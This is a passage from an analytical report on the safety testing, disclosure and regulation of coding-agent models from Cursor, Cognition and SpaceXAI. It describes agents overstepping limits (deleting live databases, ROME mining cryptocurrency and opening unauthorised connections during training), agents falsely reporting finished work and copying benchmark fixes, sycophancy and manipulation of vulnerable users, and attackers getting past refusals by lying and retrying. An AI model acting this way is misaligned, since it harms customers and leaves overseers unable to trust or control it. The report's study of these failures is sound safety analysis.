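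Cognition took a different precaution with the smaller SWE-2 Flash and withheld its weights (the model's parameters) from the public. Anyone who has the weights can train away a model's refusals and run it without monitoring, and the developer can't take them back. Cognition plans a programme to share the weights with trusted partners, including research labs, and on 4 November it promised details within a few weeks.

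Cognition's own results suggest that this restriction may achieve less than it appears to. SWE-2 Flash scored 34.8% on the test of attack skills, while GLM 5.3 Flash, a Chinese model of similar size, scored 36.0%. If attackers can download that model, as they can the earlier GLM-5, they lose little by not having SWE-2 Flash. The restriction does keep one more such model out of circulation, and Cognition can lift it later, whereas it couldn't undo a public release. But it also keeps most outside researchers from testing the model closely. The sharing programme could solve that problem if participants are allowed to publish what they find.

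### What outside surveys found

Researchers at Stanford score model developers' disclosures against a fixed list of questions in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In the December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI no points for explaining how it uses data from its products in training or how it tells users about this. To earn the second point, a company must explain how users of its five largest sources of such data learn that it trains on their data, and quoting a general privacy policy wasn't enough.

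The rating predates Grok 4.5, so it doesn't cover Cursor's data. By the same standard, the footnote about Cursor would probably count as some progress on the first question, since it at least names a product. It wouldn't count toward the second, because neither Grok card explains how Cursor's users learned that their sessions would train Grok.

Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares the EU summaries of 11 models from nine providers. Only xAI, OpenAI and Meta answered yes to all six types of data source, including user data. He found these answers more informative than the ones about size, because the top size category, "more than 10 trillion tokens", has no upper limit and includes both Grok 4.5 and an open model with three billion parameters. A yes to user data is also broad, since it can cover chat messages, posts on a social network or a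 company's private code.

### Is thin documentation defensible?

Cursor or Cognition could argue, with some justification, that a specialised coding model doesn't need the tests given to a general chatbot. Training on code probably adds little to a model's knowledge of biological viruses, so a small company could reasonably run a quick check instead of repeating every expensive biology test.

But xAI rejected the general argument. Its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports tests of a coding model for misuse, concerning tendencies and dangerous abilities, and explains that people could also use the model for general chat. Composer is less exposed to general use because Cursor offers it only inside its own product, but people can still use it there for more than programming projects. Willison had it draw a pelican riding a bicycle on the day Composer 1 came out. Specialising in code also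 makes one of the main dangers more relevant, since skill at finding and fixing flaws is useful for attacks.

Another possible defence is that the developer of the base model has already documented it. This defence doesn't work for Composer 1 or SWE-1, whose bases are undisclosed. Among later models, Maynard found an EU training summary for Thinking Machines' Inkling family, which includes the base of SWE-2 Flash, but none for Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2 and 2.5. He notes that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, may not have needed to publish one, and that its technical report describes about 15 trillion training tokens.

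Even excellent documentation of a base model would not cover what further training changed, such as SWE-1.7's refusals and SWE-2.1's hacking skills. A derived model's card could be short, linking to the base model's documentation and adding new results for whatever the further training may have changed. For any coding model, those results would cover refusals, hacking ability and behaviour as an agent.

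Companies that sell to large customers can also point to security audits such as a SOC 2 report, which gives an independent auditor's opinion on how a company controls access to its systems and protects customers' data. This matters a great deal for a company that stores other firms' code, but the auditor examines the company, not the model. A company can therefore receive a favorable opinion even if its agent deletes the wrong database or obeys instructions hidden in a file.

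### Did joining SpaceX improve disclosure?

xAI had an uneven record before it worked with Cursor. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described a launch with no system card in July 2025, and the date on xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is 20 August, more than a month later. With Grok 4.5 the delay shrank to six days, and the card for Grok 4.6 appeared on the day of release, which SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) also dates to 12 August. On xAI's *Trust & Safety* page, the company writes that it publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models. If it hasn't published one for Grok 4.7, it has broken that commitment with the first Grok model released after it bought Cursor.

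Cursor users who choose Grok 4.5 or 4.6 can read safety results, which Cursor never provided for Composer. The partnership is probably only part of the reason, because xAI was already publishing cards for its general models and would have faced criticism if it had stopped. Users of Composer 2.5, which Cursor still sells, seem to have gained nothing, even though Cursor's new owner once published a card for a coding model of its own.

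SpaceXAI could close much of this gap with tests it has already used. In April, it ran AgentHarm, AgentDojo and an automated alignment audit on Grok 4.20. It could run the same tests on Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.7 inside Cursor, with the tools and permissions customers' agents have, and publish the results alongside those from April.

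## What harm can these agents do in use?

A coding agent can cause harm in three main ways: it can help a user commit crimes, do damage while carrying out a legitimate task, or report work it never did. News stories about these harms are easy to misread because they often name the product and pay less attention to the model. Cursor offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alongside its own model, Composer, so an incident in Cursor may have nothing to do with Composer. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that Cursor "is operated by Anthropic". The title of The Moscow Times' *Русскоязычные хакеры взломали 7 компаний с помощью ИИ от Илона Маска* (2026) attributes a series of break-ins to AI "from Elon Musk". In both cases the model was Anthropic's Claude, and Musk's SpaceX didn't yet own Cursor.

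### How well the models attack software

The published tests of hacking skill do cover the companies' own models. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.5 scored 80.4% on CyberGym with its usual safeguards off. CyberGym contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) explains that an agent succeeds mainly by producing an input that triggers the flaw and crashes the program. SpaceXAI's description also mentions working exploits, meaning attacks that use a flaw to gain control, but its score is the share of flaws the model reproduced, and crashing a program falls far short of controlling it. The test also no longer separates strong models well, since Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored only 3.4 points higher than Grok 4.5.

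Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench measures how far a model can get beyond crashing a program. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, with the engine's normal defences on. The agent receives the developers' fix, which shows where the flaw was, and tries to complete up to 16 steps that end with running its own code. Automatic checks confirm each step. In May 2026, most publicly available models could cause crashes, but only GPT-5.5 reached the last step, on one flaw. Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview reached it on 18 flaws.

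Cognition reports a score of 80% for SWE-2.1, but the model may have taken control in fewer than 80% of cases. If every step counted equally, a model that completed 13 of the 16 steps on every flaw would score 81% without ever running its own code.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of software. Its 898 tasks come from ordinary programs, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system. The agent starts with an input that triggers a flaw and must turn it into an attack that retrieves a "flag", a secret string that only unauthorised code can reach. A second AI agent reviews the attempt and counts it as a success only if the first agent used the intended flaw. Cognition published the following scores.

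| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym: success with the intended flaw | ExploitGym: flag captured by any route |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 36.1% | 12.1% | 18.1% |
| SWE-2.1 | 80.0% | 27.3% | 44.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 74.7% | 20.7% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 34.5% | Not given |

The last column is probably the most useful for judging danger, because a criminal can use any flaw that lets him in. About two in five of SWE-2.1's captures came by a route the testers hadn't intended.

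The scores also depend on how long the model works. Wang and colleagues stopped each attempt after two hours, and in May the best model, Mythos Preview, succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17%. Cognition charts the tasks its models solve over up to six hours, and SWE-2.1 keeps solving more during that time, so its 27.3% isn't directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 17%. Cognition also offers a version of SWE-2.1 that runs ten times as fast and recommends it for urgent repairs during an attack, but the same speed would help an attacker who got past the safeguards.

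How much these skills help criminals depends on the safeguards. In SpaceXAI's internal HackerBench test, Grok 4.5 with its standard safeguards complied with 7.8% of the harmful or borderline hacking requests it should have refused. Users can improve their odds by trying again, which is how criminals using Cursor got past refusals. Ten attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time if each had an independent 7.8% chance, though real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse a similar one.

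### Which model did the criminals use?

In spring 2026 a ransomware gang called Aur0ra used Cursor's agent to help break into at least seven companies, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Ya Libnan (*Russian-speaking cybercriminals of Israeli startup used SpaceX's Cursor AI tool to hack*, 2026). The victims included a Belgian maker of cleaning products, a German maker of garage doors and a title insurer in Louisiana. The security company Gambit Security discovered the campaign because the gang had accidentally left a server containing records of 28 sessions open to the internet.

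The agent was running Claude Sonnet 4.5. OODA Loop's *Ransomware operator ran Cursor Agent inside ten victim networks* gives the model identifier from the recovered files, "claude-4.5-sonnet-thinking". Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* also names Claude Sonnet. It reports ten victims, while Reuters counted at least seven confirmed breaches.

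Reuters couldn't determine how much the agent contributed to the break-ins. Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, estimated that it probably made the hackers 30% to 50% faster. But the gang gave the agent stolen credentials or an existing way into each network, and Gambit's researchers found that most of its commands failed at the first attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was weaker than Anthropic's best model at the time of the report, so a stronger model might have failed less often.

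Sela said the agent refused a handful of requests, but the hackers lied about the purpose of their work and almost always got their way after restarting the conversation. Cursor passes prompts on to the model's supplier, so both companies had a chance to notice the campaign. Neither replied to Reuters, and outsiders don't know whether either noticed. The case is evidence about Claude's refusals and Cursor's monitoring, but not about how Composer would have responded to the same requests. Cursor hasn't published refusal tests that would help answer that question.

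### Databases and files deleted by mistake

The best-known accident of 2026 also involved Claude running in Cursor. In April, the agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software handles bookings for car rental firms. Tom's Hardware's *Claude powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion destroyed the backups too and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

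The agent made the mistake in a staging environment, a copy of a system that programmers use for testing, but the damage reached the live data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The agent had access to a token, a kind of digital key, that worked across environments. PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, let a single command delete a storage volume without confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same volume. PocketOS began to rebuild its records by hand. A report in the AI Incident Database credits a "happy ending" to Railway's involvement.

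Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes a similar accident in July. Claude Opus 5 wrongly treated a live system as a test system and destroyed its database. Backups restored only part of the data. Antipov called the case a lesson in the harm unlimited permissions can cause.

Frontier developers' own products have the same problem. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes how Anthropic's Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files in September. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, a Windows feature that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another. A program that doesn't recognise a junction can delete the original files while seeming to delete a copy.

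All three accidents involved Claude models, so they don't show how often Composer or an SWE model would make the same mistakes. But with the same token at PocketOS, Composer could have sent the same command, and Railway would have carried it out. Narrower permissions, a confirmation step and backups stored elsewhere would limit the damage from any model. The choice of model still matters, because a model that checks which system it is connected to before deleting anything will need those protections less often.

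### ROME's unauthorised actions during training

An application company's own model can also exceed its permissions before it reaches any customer. *Let It Flow* (2025), by the team behind the iFlow command-line coding tool, reports that this happened during the training of ROME, an agent model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3. The first warning came when a cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic leaving the training servers. The team at first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but comparing the firewall's records with the training logs showed that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

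The agent opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody asked it to do either, and its assigned tasks didn't require it. SWE-2.1's sandbox escapes, by contrast, occurred in a test in which the model was told to try to escape.

The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agent for completing tasks with tools and apparently did too little to discourage harmful side effects. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't compare the agent with one that had the same tools and no reinforcement learning, so the model may have learned some of these actions from its earlier training data. Either way, the sandbox allowed connections that it should have blocked.

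To address this, the team built tasks with hidden security traps and included examples of an agent completing them safely in later training. Cursor and Cognition also train agents with reinforcement learning in simulated environments, so the case is more relevant to their models than the Claude accidents are. The problem hadn't shown up in the training curves, so the case also shows the value of monitoring that doesn't depend on the training software.

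### When the agent says it has finished

A false report can hide other damage. Suppose the agent tells the programmer with the sales-tax bug that it fixed the calculation and ran all the tests, but it never ran them. She may release the change without checking it.

SpaceXAI measures this problem with FalseClaimBench, an internal test that compares an agent's account of its work with the final state of the files. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true in 84% of cases, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 38% for GLM 5.2. This is encouraging because Grok was trained partly on Cursor's data and still did better than the other two models, but it doesn't show that training on users' sessions helped.

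Outsiders also have good reasons to repeat the test. SpaceXAI chose the tasks and wrote the scoring rules, and may have trained Grok to do well on similar tasks. The result could also depend on how many claims each model makes per report. Suppose two models' claims each have a 92% chance of being true, independently of one another. If one model makes two claims per report, about 85% of its reports will be fully true (0.92² ≈ 0.85), compared with about 61% if the other makes six (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61). That gap is nearly as large as the one between Grok and Opus, even though each claim is equally likely to be true. The card doesn't give the number of claims per report.

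### Copied answers on coding benchmarks

Agents can also appear to have solved a problem when they have looked up the answer. Many coding benchmarks use old bugs from public projects, and the real fixes are often still online. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain), Cursor describes using an AI auditor to examine 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 on one such benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The auditor classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the fix. Opus found most of these fixes on the web and others in the project's stored history. One agent obtained hidden test files and wrote the expected error message directly into its code.

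Cursor then removed the project history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer's score fell by 7.5 points and Opus's by 9.1.

The Opus figures suggest that the model often copied fixes it could have worked out itself. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of its original score (63% of 87.1), but blocking retrieval lowered the score by only 14 points. Some of that drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. Cursor gives no retrieval share for Composer, but its larger drop suggests that Composer depended more on what it could look up.

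Cursor published a result that made its own model look bad, though it also has an interest in casting doubt on public benchmarks because it prefers its private CursorBench. Others have found the same leaks, and the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar repairs to the benchmark. In another test, described in Superconductor's *Preventing agent cheating*, only Composer 2.5 and Cursor's Auto setting tried to fetch more project history after finding that the testers had cut it off. Both run in Cursor's harness, so the harness may be partly responsible.

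Training on sessions probably isn't the main cause of this habit. On SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a version of the benchmark with protections against copying, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 lost 21.48 points once testers closed the leaks (Vaughan, 2026). That is close to Composer's loss, though the tests differ. Jain found much smaller gaps for GPT models and a gap of under one point for the older Opus 4.6.

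The benchmark score misleads buyers by overstating how well the agent will handle a new bug, which has no published fix. The same habit of taking the easiest route can also be dangerous in a customer's system, where the agent may finish a task by using a token that happens to work, as happened at PocketOS.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests for shortcuts without relying on old bugs. The agent sees tests that check each feature separately, while hidden tests combine the features as a real user would. In the online shop, the visible tests might check the sales tax and a discount code separately, and a hidden test might apply both to one order. An agent that writes code only to satisfy the visible tests tends to fail the hidden one. Outside researchers could use this method to compare Composer and SWE models with their base models.

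### No rate of harm per session

Most real-world evidence consists of individual cases or totals. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes several hacking campaigns in detail but gives no overall figures for the misuse the company detects (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*).

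Without the number of sessions, such counts can't show which model is safer. Suppose model A causes ten serious deletions in ten million sessions, and model B causes four in two million. A will appear in more news stories, but B is twice as likely to cause a deletion in a given session. Claude appears in all the accidents described here, but that may be only because so many programmers use it.

Small tests can't show how often agents make serious deletions, because they would probably miss events this rare. Even 300,000 sessions without a deletion would show only, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about one in 100,000 sessions. Companies that run popular agents have enough sessions to measure rates this low, but neither Cursor nor Cognition has published an incident rate for each model. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether agents trained on users' sessions are more or less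 safe than others.

Cursor is well placed to compare the harm done by Composer and other companies' models, because customers use them in the same product. Simply comparing its logs could mislead, since users may give stronger models harder tasks and wider permissions. But in the Auto setting Cursor chooses the model, so it could randomly assign similar sessions to different models, as it did when it tested whether users kept Composer's edits. It could also count less serious events, such as deletions that users blocked or reversed, which would give a useful answer much sooner than waiting for another database to be lost.

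## Can a model that changes every few hours be evaluated before release?

A system card describes one checkpoint of a model. Cursor has released new checkpoints of Composer as often as every five hours. If testers spent two weeks examining one checkpoint, Cursor could release up to 67 newer ones in that time. If each update changes the model only slightly, the findings would still apply fairly well to the next few versions, but less well with each later update.

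### Which models still change this way?

Cursor first described real-time RL for Composer 1.5. A few weeks after Composer 2 came out, Federico Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor was updating the live model every few hours and trying to shorten the interval. The evidence that Composer 2.5 is updated this often is weaker. In August 2026 its product page still mentioned an improved checkpoint "multiple times a day", but the sentence looks like a blurb for an older article. Jackson and colleagues also wrote that they were exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, which would multiply the number of models to test.

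SpaceXAI (now SpaceXSI) seems to release its Grok models in the conventional way. Its *Release Notes* show gaps of five to six weeks between Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, with no versions in between. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes several stages of training, none of which uses live users' reactions. Cursor also reports that third parties tested Grok 4.6 extensively after its release, which is much easier when a model stays the same for weeks. Cursor's product page also lists an official model card for Grok 4.7 from SpaceXAI.

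Still, release notes can leave out changes. In August 2025 xAI disclosed that it had quietly released Grok Code Fast 1 under a codename a week earlier and had since deployed several new checkpoints in response to feedback. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a vendor's blog post and a weak source, claims that Grok 4.20 learned from real-world use every week. Rapid updating is well documented for Composer until spring 2026 and possible for Composer 2.5, but there is no good evidence of it for Grok 4.5 to 4.7.

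### What fits into five hours

Cursor decides whether to release a model by running automated tests, which are fairly realistic. To evaluate Composer 2 during training, it ran a frozen copy of its production servers and editor, so the tests reproduced what users would see. One of its computing clusters can start more than 500 virtual machines a second. Thousands of coding tasks could fit into a few hours, and so could automated tests of refusals, prompt injection and unauthorised deletions.

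Expert testing is harder to fit into a few hours, because skilled attackers need time to learn how a model behaves and to follow up on a promising weakness. Automated tests also miss some of what these experts notice. Cursor writes that traits such as communication style are "not well captured by existing benchmarks".

Other effects take weeks to appear, no matter how many machines a company has. A programmer may gradually stop reading an agent's changes because they are usually fine, or a project may become harder to maintain after hundreds of acceptable edits. Evaluators can look for early signs of these problems in a five-hour test, but they can't measure the outcome.

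### How many sessions reveal a rare action?

Suppose an agent takes a harmful action, such as deleting a live database, once in n sessions on average, and that sessions are independent. The probability that N sessions contain no such action is

(1 − 1/n)ᴺ ≈ e^(−N/n)

For a 95% chance of seeing the action at least once, the chance of never seeing it has to fall to 0.05, which gives N = n ln 20, or about 3n.

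The table applies this rule to two rates. It uses $0.44 as the cost of a test session, which is the cost per task that Cursor reports for Composer 2.5 on CursorBench. Cursor doesn't publish how many sessions Composer handles, so the last column assumes two million a day.

| How often the action occurs | Sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cost of that many tests | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 tests | Average number in five hours of live use |
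|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 sessions | 30,000 | $13,200 | 10% | 42 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 sessions | 3 million | $1.3 million | 0.1% | 0.4 |

A company of Cursor's size could afford 30,000 test sessions for each checkpoint. At the fastest release pace, three million sessions per checkpoint would cost over $6 million a day, and if each session took ten minutes, 100,000 would have to run at once.

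Live use provides far more sessions, but customers bear the harm. With two million sessions a day, the more common action would happen to about 42 customers before the next checkpoint. The rarer one would have a 34% chance of happening at all in that time. If staff learn of only one case in ten, they need ten times as many sessions to have the same chance of detecting an action as they would if they learned of every case.

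Tests can be much more efficient if they start in a dangerous situation. Suppose an agent comes across a token for a live database in one session out of 10,000, and then misuses it one time in 100. The overall rate of misuse is one in a million, but a tester who begins every session with the token in view needs only about 300 sessions, costing $132, to be likely to see it. Cursor can already save a test machine mid-session and copy it, so it could rerun the same moment many times. Cursor also uses customers' feedback to design evaluations, according to AI Engineer's summary of Lee Robinson's talk, so a near miss reported by one customer could become a test for every later checkpoint.

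This method works only for dangers somebody has thought of. It also depends on the agent behaving in the test as it would in a real project, but Cassano has seen models behave differently in simulations.

### Small changes in the same direction

A release test that compares each checkpoint only with the one before it can miss a large change that happens gradually. Suppose Composer asks for confirmation before deleting a database in 95% of test cases, and each update lowers that share by 0.1 percentage points. With 1,000 test cases, chance alone typically makes two checkpoints' results differ by about one point, so no single comparison would reveal the decline. After 144 updates, the share would be below 81%.

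A stricter release check also blocks more harmless updates. If a company runs 20 independent tests and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of harmless updates will fail at least one. A company that wants to release several times a day therefore has a reason to tolerate small declines.

Comparing every new checkpoint with the same older one works better. After 20 updates, or roughly four days, the total decline in this example would reach two points, about twice the usual noise. Jackson and colleagues describe checking whether an update is worse than "the previous one", which suggests that Cursor compares each version with the one before it, though it may also keep an older reference.

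Random changes are less worrying because they mostly cancel out. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the share by 0.1 points, the typical change after 144 updates would be 1.2 points (0.1 × √144). Large drift requires something that consistently pushes updates in one direction, such as the flawed reward that led Composer to ask needless questions. Comparing the model with a fixed reference can reveal drift only in behaviour that somebody measures.

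### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user feedback pushing a released model in a bad direction involved a chatbot. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

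According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to its model added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of the update with and without the ratings, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

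The model generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on signals such as users' ratings, and people often rate flattery highly.

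By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night its staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Composer's fastest schedule, a model could have gone through 14 checkpoints in the three days before OpenAI recognised the problem, and staff would then have had to work out which one to restore.

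OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user metrics looked good. It also planned an opt-in trial phase for some updates and said it would publish known limitations even for small updates. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The account is credible because OpenAI admits to overruling its own testers, but its promises don't show how well the new process worked.

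A coding company could make the same mistake with different signals. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback", and Composer also learns from short-term feedback. Whether users keep an edit probably depends more on the quality of the work than a thumbs-up does, but an agent can still win approval by confidently reporting that all the tests passed.

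### When only some users are easy to fool

Months before the GPT-4o update, researchers had warned about training on user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded such behavior. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

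Manipulation of a small group of vulnerable users would hardly show in average results. If it raised approval among the vulnerable 2% from 60% to 90%, overall approval would rise by only 0.6 points, which would look like a small improvement. For a coding agent, the vulnerable users might be beginners who never run the tests themselves. A company could check for this by giving the agent the same task from simulated users of different skill levels and comparing how honestly it reports its work to each.

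These experiments used simulated people whose weaknesses the researchers had designed, so they show what such training can produce but not how often it happens in a real product. The general warning gained support later, when GPT-4o, which had hundreds of millions of users, became too eager to please after OpenAI gave their ratings more influence. OpenAI didn't report that the model had singled out vulnerable users. Composer also exploited a reward by asking needless questions, but there was no sign that it deceived anyone.

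### Slowing releases down, and what it costs

The easiest improvement is to keep one thoroughly tested checkpoint as a reference and compare every later version with it. A company could also let customers stay on that checkpoint, but it would then have to run two versions of a large model and correct serious faults in both. Cursor would lose little training data by offering the fixed checkpoint to business teams, because they have privacy mode on by default. Fixed versions still get retired, though. SpaceXSI marked Grok Voice 2.0 for retirement 11 weeks after releasing it, and it automatically upgrades customers who use the "latest" label.

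A public change log would list each checkpoint's identifier, release time and main test results. Few customers would read 144 entries a month, but after an accident an investigator could look up which model had been running and what had changed. The company already has most of this information. Publishing it might help competitors, and a detailed description of a weakness could help attackers until the company has fixed it.

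Staged release limits how many customers a new fault affects. If a new checkpoint handled 1% of two million daily sessions, it would take a day and a half to reach the 30,000 sessions needed for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful action that occurs once in 10,000 sessions. About three customers would be harmed on average, compared with 300 if the checkpoint had handled every session over that period. But a company can't wait a day and a half for each checkpoint and still release one to everyone every five hours.

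Automatic rollback restores an earlier version when a warning measure, such as the share of blocked deletions, crosses a limit. It is fast if the company keeps the old checkpoint ready, but it can't bring back a deleted database or remove bad code from customers' projects. If the model has drifted gradually, the previous checkpoint may be nearly as bad as the current one, so the company needs the tested reference to fall back on.

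A company could run a full evaluation, including attacks by experts, each time its model has changed by a set amount. It could measure the change as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current model and the last one it fully evaluated. This measure can miss rare dangers. If the chance of a destructive command rose from one in a million sessions to one in 10,000, the divergence might grow by as little as 0.0004. A time limit or a jump in hacking ability should therefore also trigger a full evaluation. During the expert attacks, the company must either pause its updates or accept that the experts are testing an older model.

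### The case for updating quickly

A company that can replace its model within hours can also correct a fault that quickly. Suppose a fault affects 100 sessions a day until the next release corrects it. It would affect about 21 sessions if that release came five hours later, but 4,000 if it came 40 days later, which was the gap between Grok 4.6 and 4.7. A slow, careful process can therefore leave a known fault in place for longer.

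This is a good argument for fast repairs, but not for releasing every routine update as quickly. OpenAI used a new system prompt to reduce the harm from GPT-4o before replacing the model. A coding company could likewise block a dangerous command in the harness or restore an earlier checkpoint within hours, while new checkpoints trained on users' reactions went through a staged release. The emergency repair would also need testing, but the tests could begin with the fault it was meant to fix.

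Cassano expects the interval between Cursor's updates to grow again as agents take on longer tasks. That would leave more time to test each checkpoint, though the test sessions would also take longer.

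## Which laws and safety frameworks cover these models?

A company decides for itself how thoroughly to test a checkpoint unless a law or a public promise binds it. Lawmakers must first choose which models to regulate, as the law firm Cravath (2026) points out. The European Union, California and New York all rely mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before anyone tests the model. But this measure is hard to apply to Composer 2.5 and SWE-2.1, because Moonshot did the first part of their training and another company did the rest.

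### How much compute went into the models?

The usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula ignores some extra work on long passages.

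Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2.5, uses 32 billion parameters per token. Moonshot trained its predecessor on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). It then continued with about 15 trillion tokens of text and images and another 0.7 trillion in longer passages, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026). This gives

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (31.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁴

operations, or 60% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and 6% of California's threshold of 10²⁶.

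Kimi K3, the base of SWE-2.1, uses 104 billion parameters per token, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot hasn't published the number of training tokens or the chips it used, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article from Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技. By the same formula, K3 would pass 10²⁵ operations at about 16 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ at about 160 trillion. If Moonshot used as many tokens as for K2.5, the total would be about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

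Reinforcement learning adds to this because the model has to generate each attempt before training on it. Generation takes about two operations per parameter for each token and training takes six, so the total is roughly 8ND operations. *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停* (许, 2026) reports that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes while training and testing K3. If each held one attempt of 100,000 tokens, and Moonshot trained on all of them, they would add about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The attempts would have to average over two million tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations on their own. K3's training compute therefore probably falls between the two thresholds.

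The computing that the companies add themselves is harder to estimate. Cursor gives no total for tokens or operations in its technical report on Composer 2, but it says it did 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5. If Kimi's 6.0 × 10²⁴ operations are the other 15%, the total is 4.0 × 10²⁵, of which Cursor added 3.4 × 10²⁵.

That figure may be too high. Using that many operations would take about 130 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, over four times as many tokens as Moonshot used for K2.5. Cursor might have measured chip time instead of operations, and chips are often partly idle during reinforcement learning. The laws count operations, so the legally relevant figure could be much lower.

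Cognition hasn't published how much compute it added to K3. SpaceXAI hasn't published the total compute for Grok 4.5 or how many parameters the model uses per token.

### When Europe treats a modified model as new

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In a compliance briefing, Tech Jacks Solutions presents 10²³ operations as the threshold above which a language model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use this figure only as an indication, so a model above it can still fall outside the definition if its range of tasks is too narrow.

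Cursor would probably struggle to argue that a coding model is narrow. Its own report lists answering questions and writing plans among Composer's common uses, and software deals with almost every subject. The argument would be much stronger for a model that only transcribes speech.

The provider, normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market, must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training content. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

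Under the 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model also becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. This threshold is indicative, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

The rule is simpler if both companies train all the model's active parameters, because N cancels out. A company that does only mid-training exceeds the threshold when it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. For reinforcement learning, which requires about 8ND of compute, the threshold is a quarter as many.

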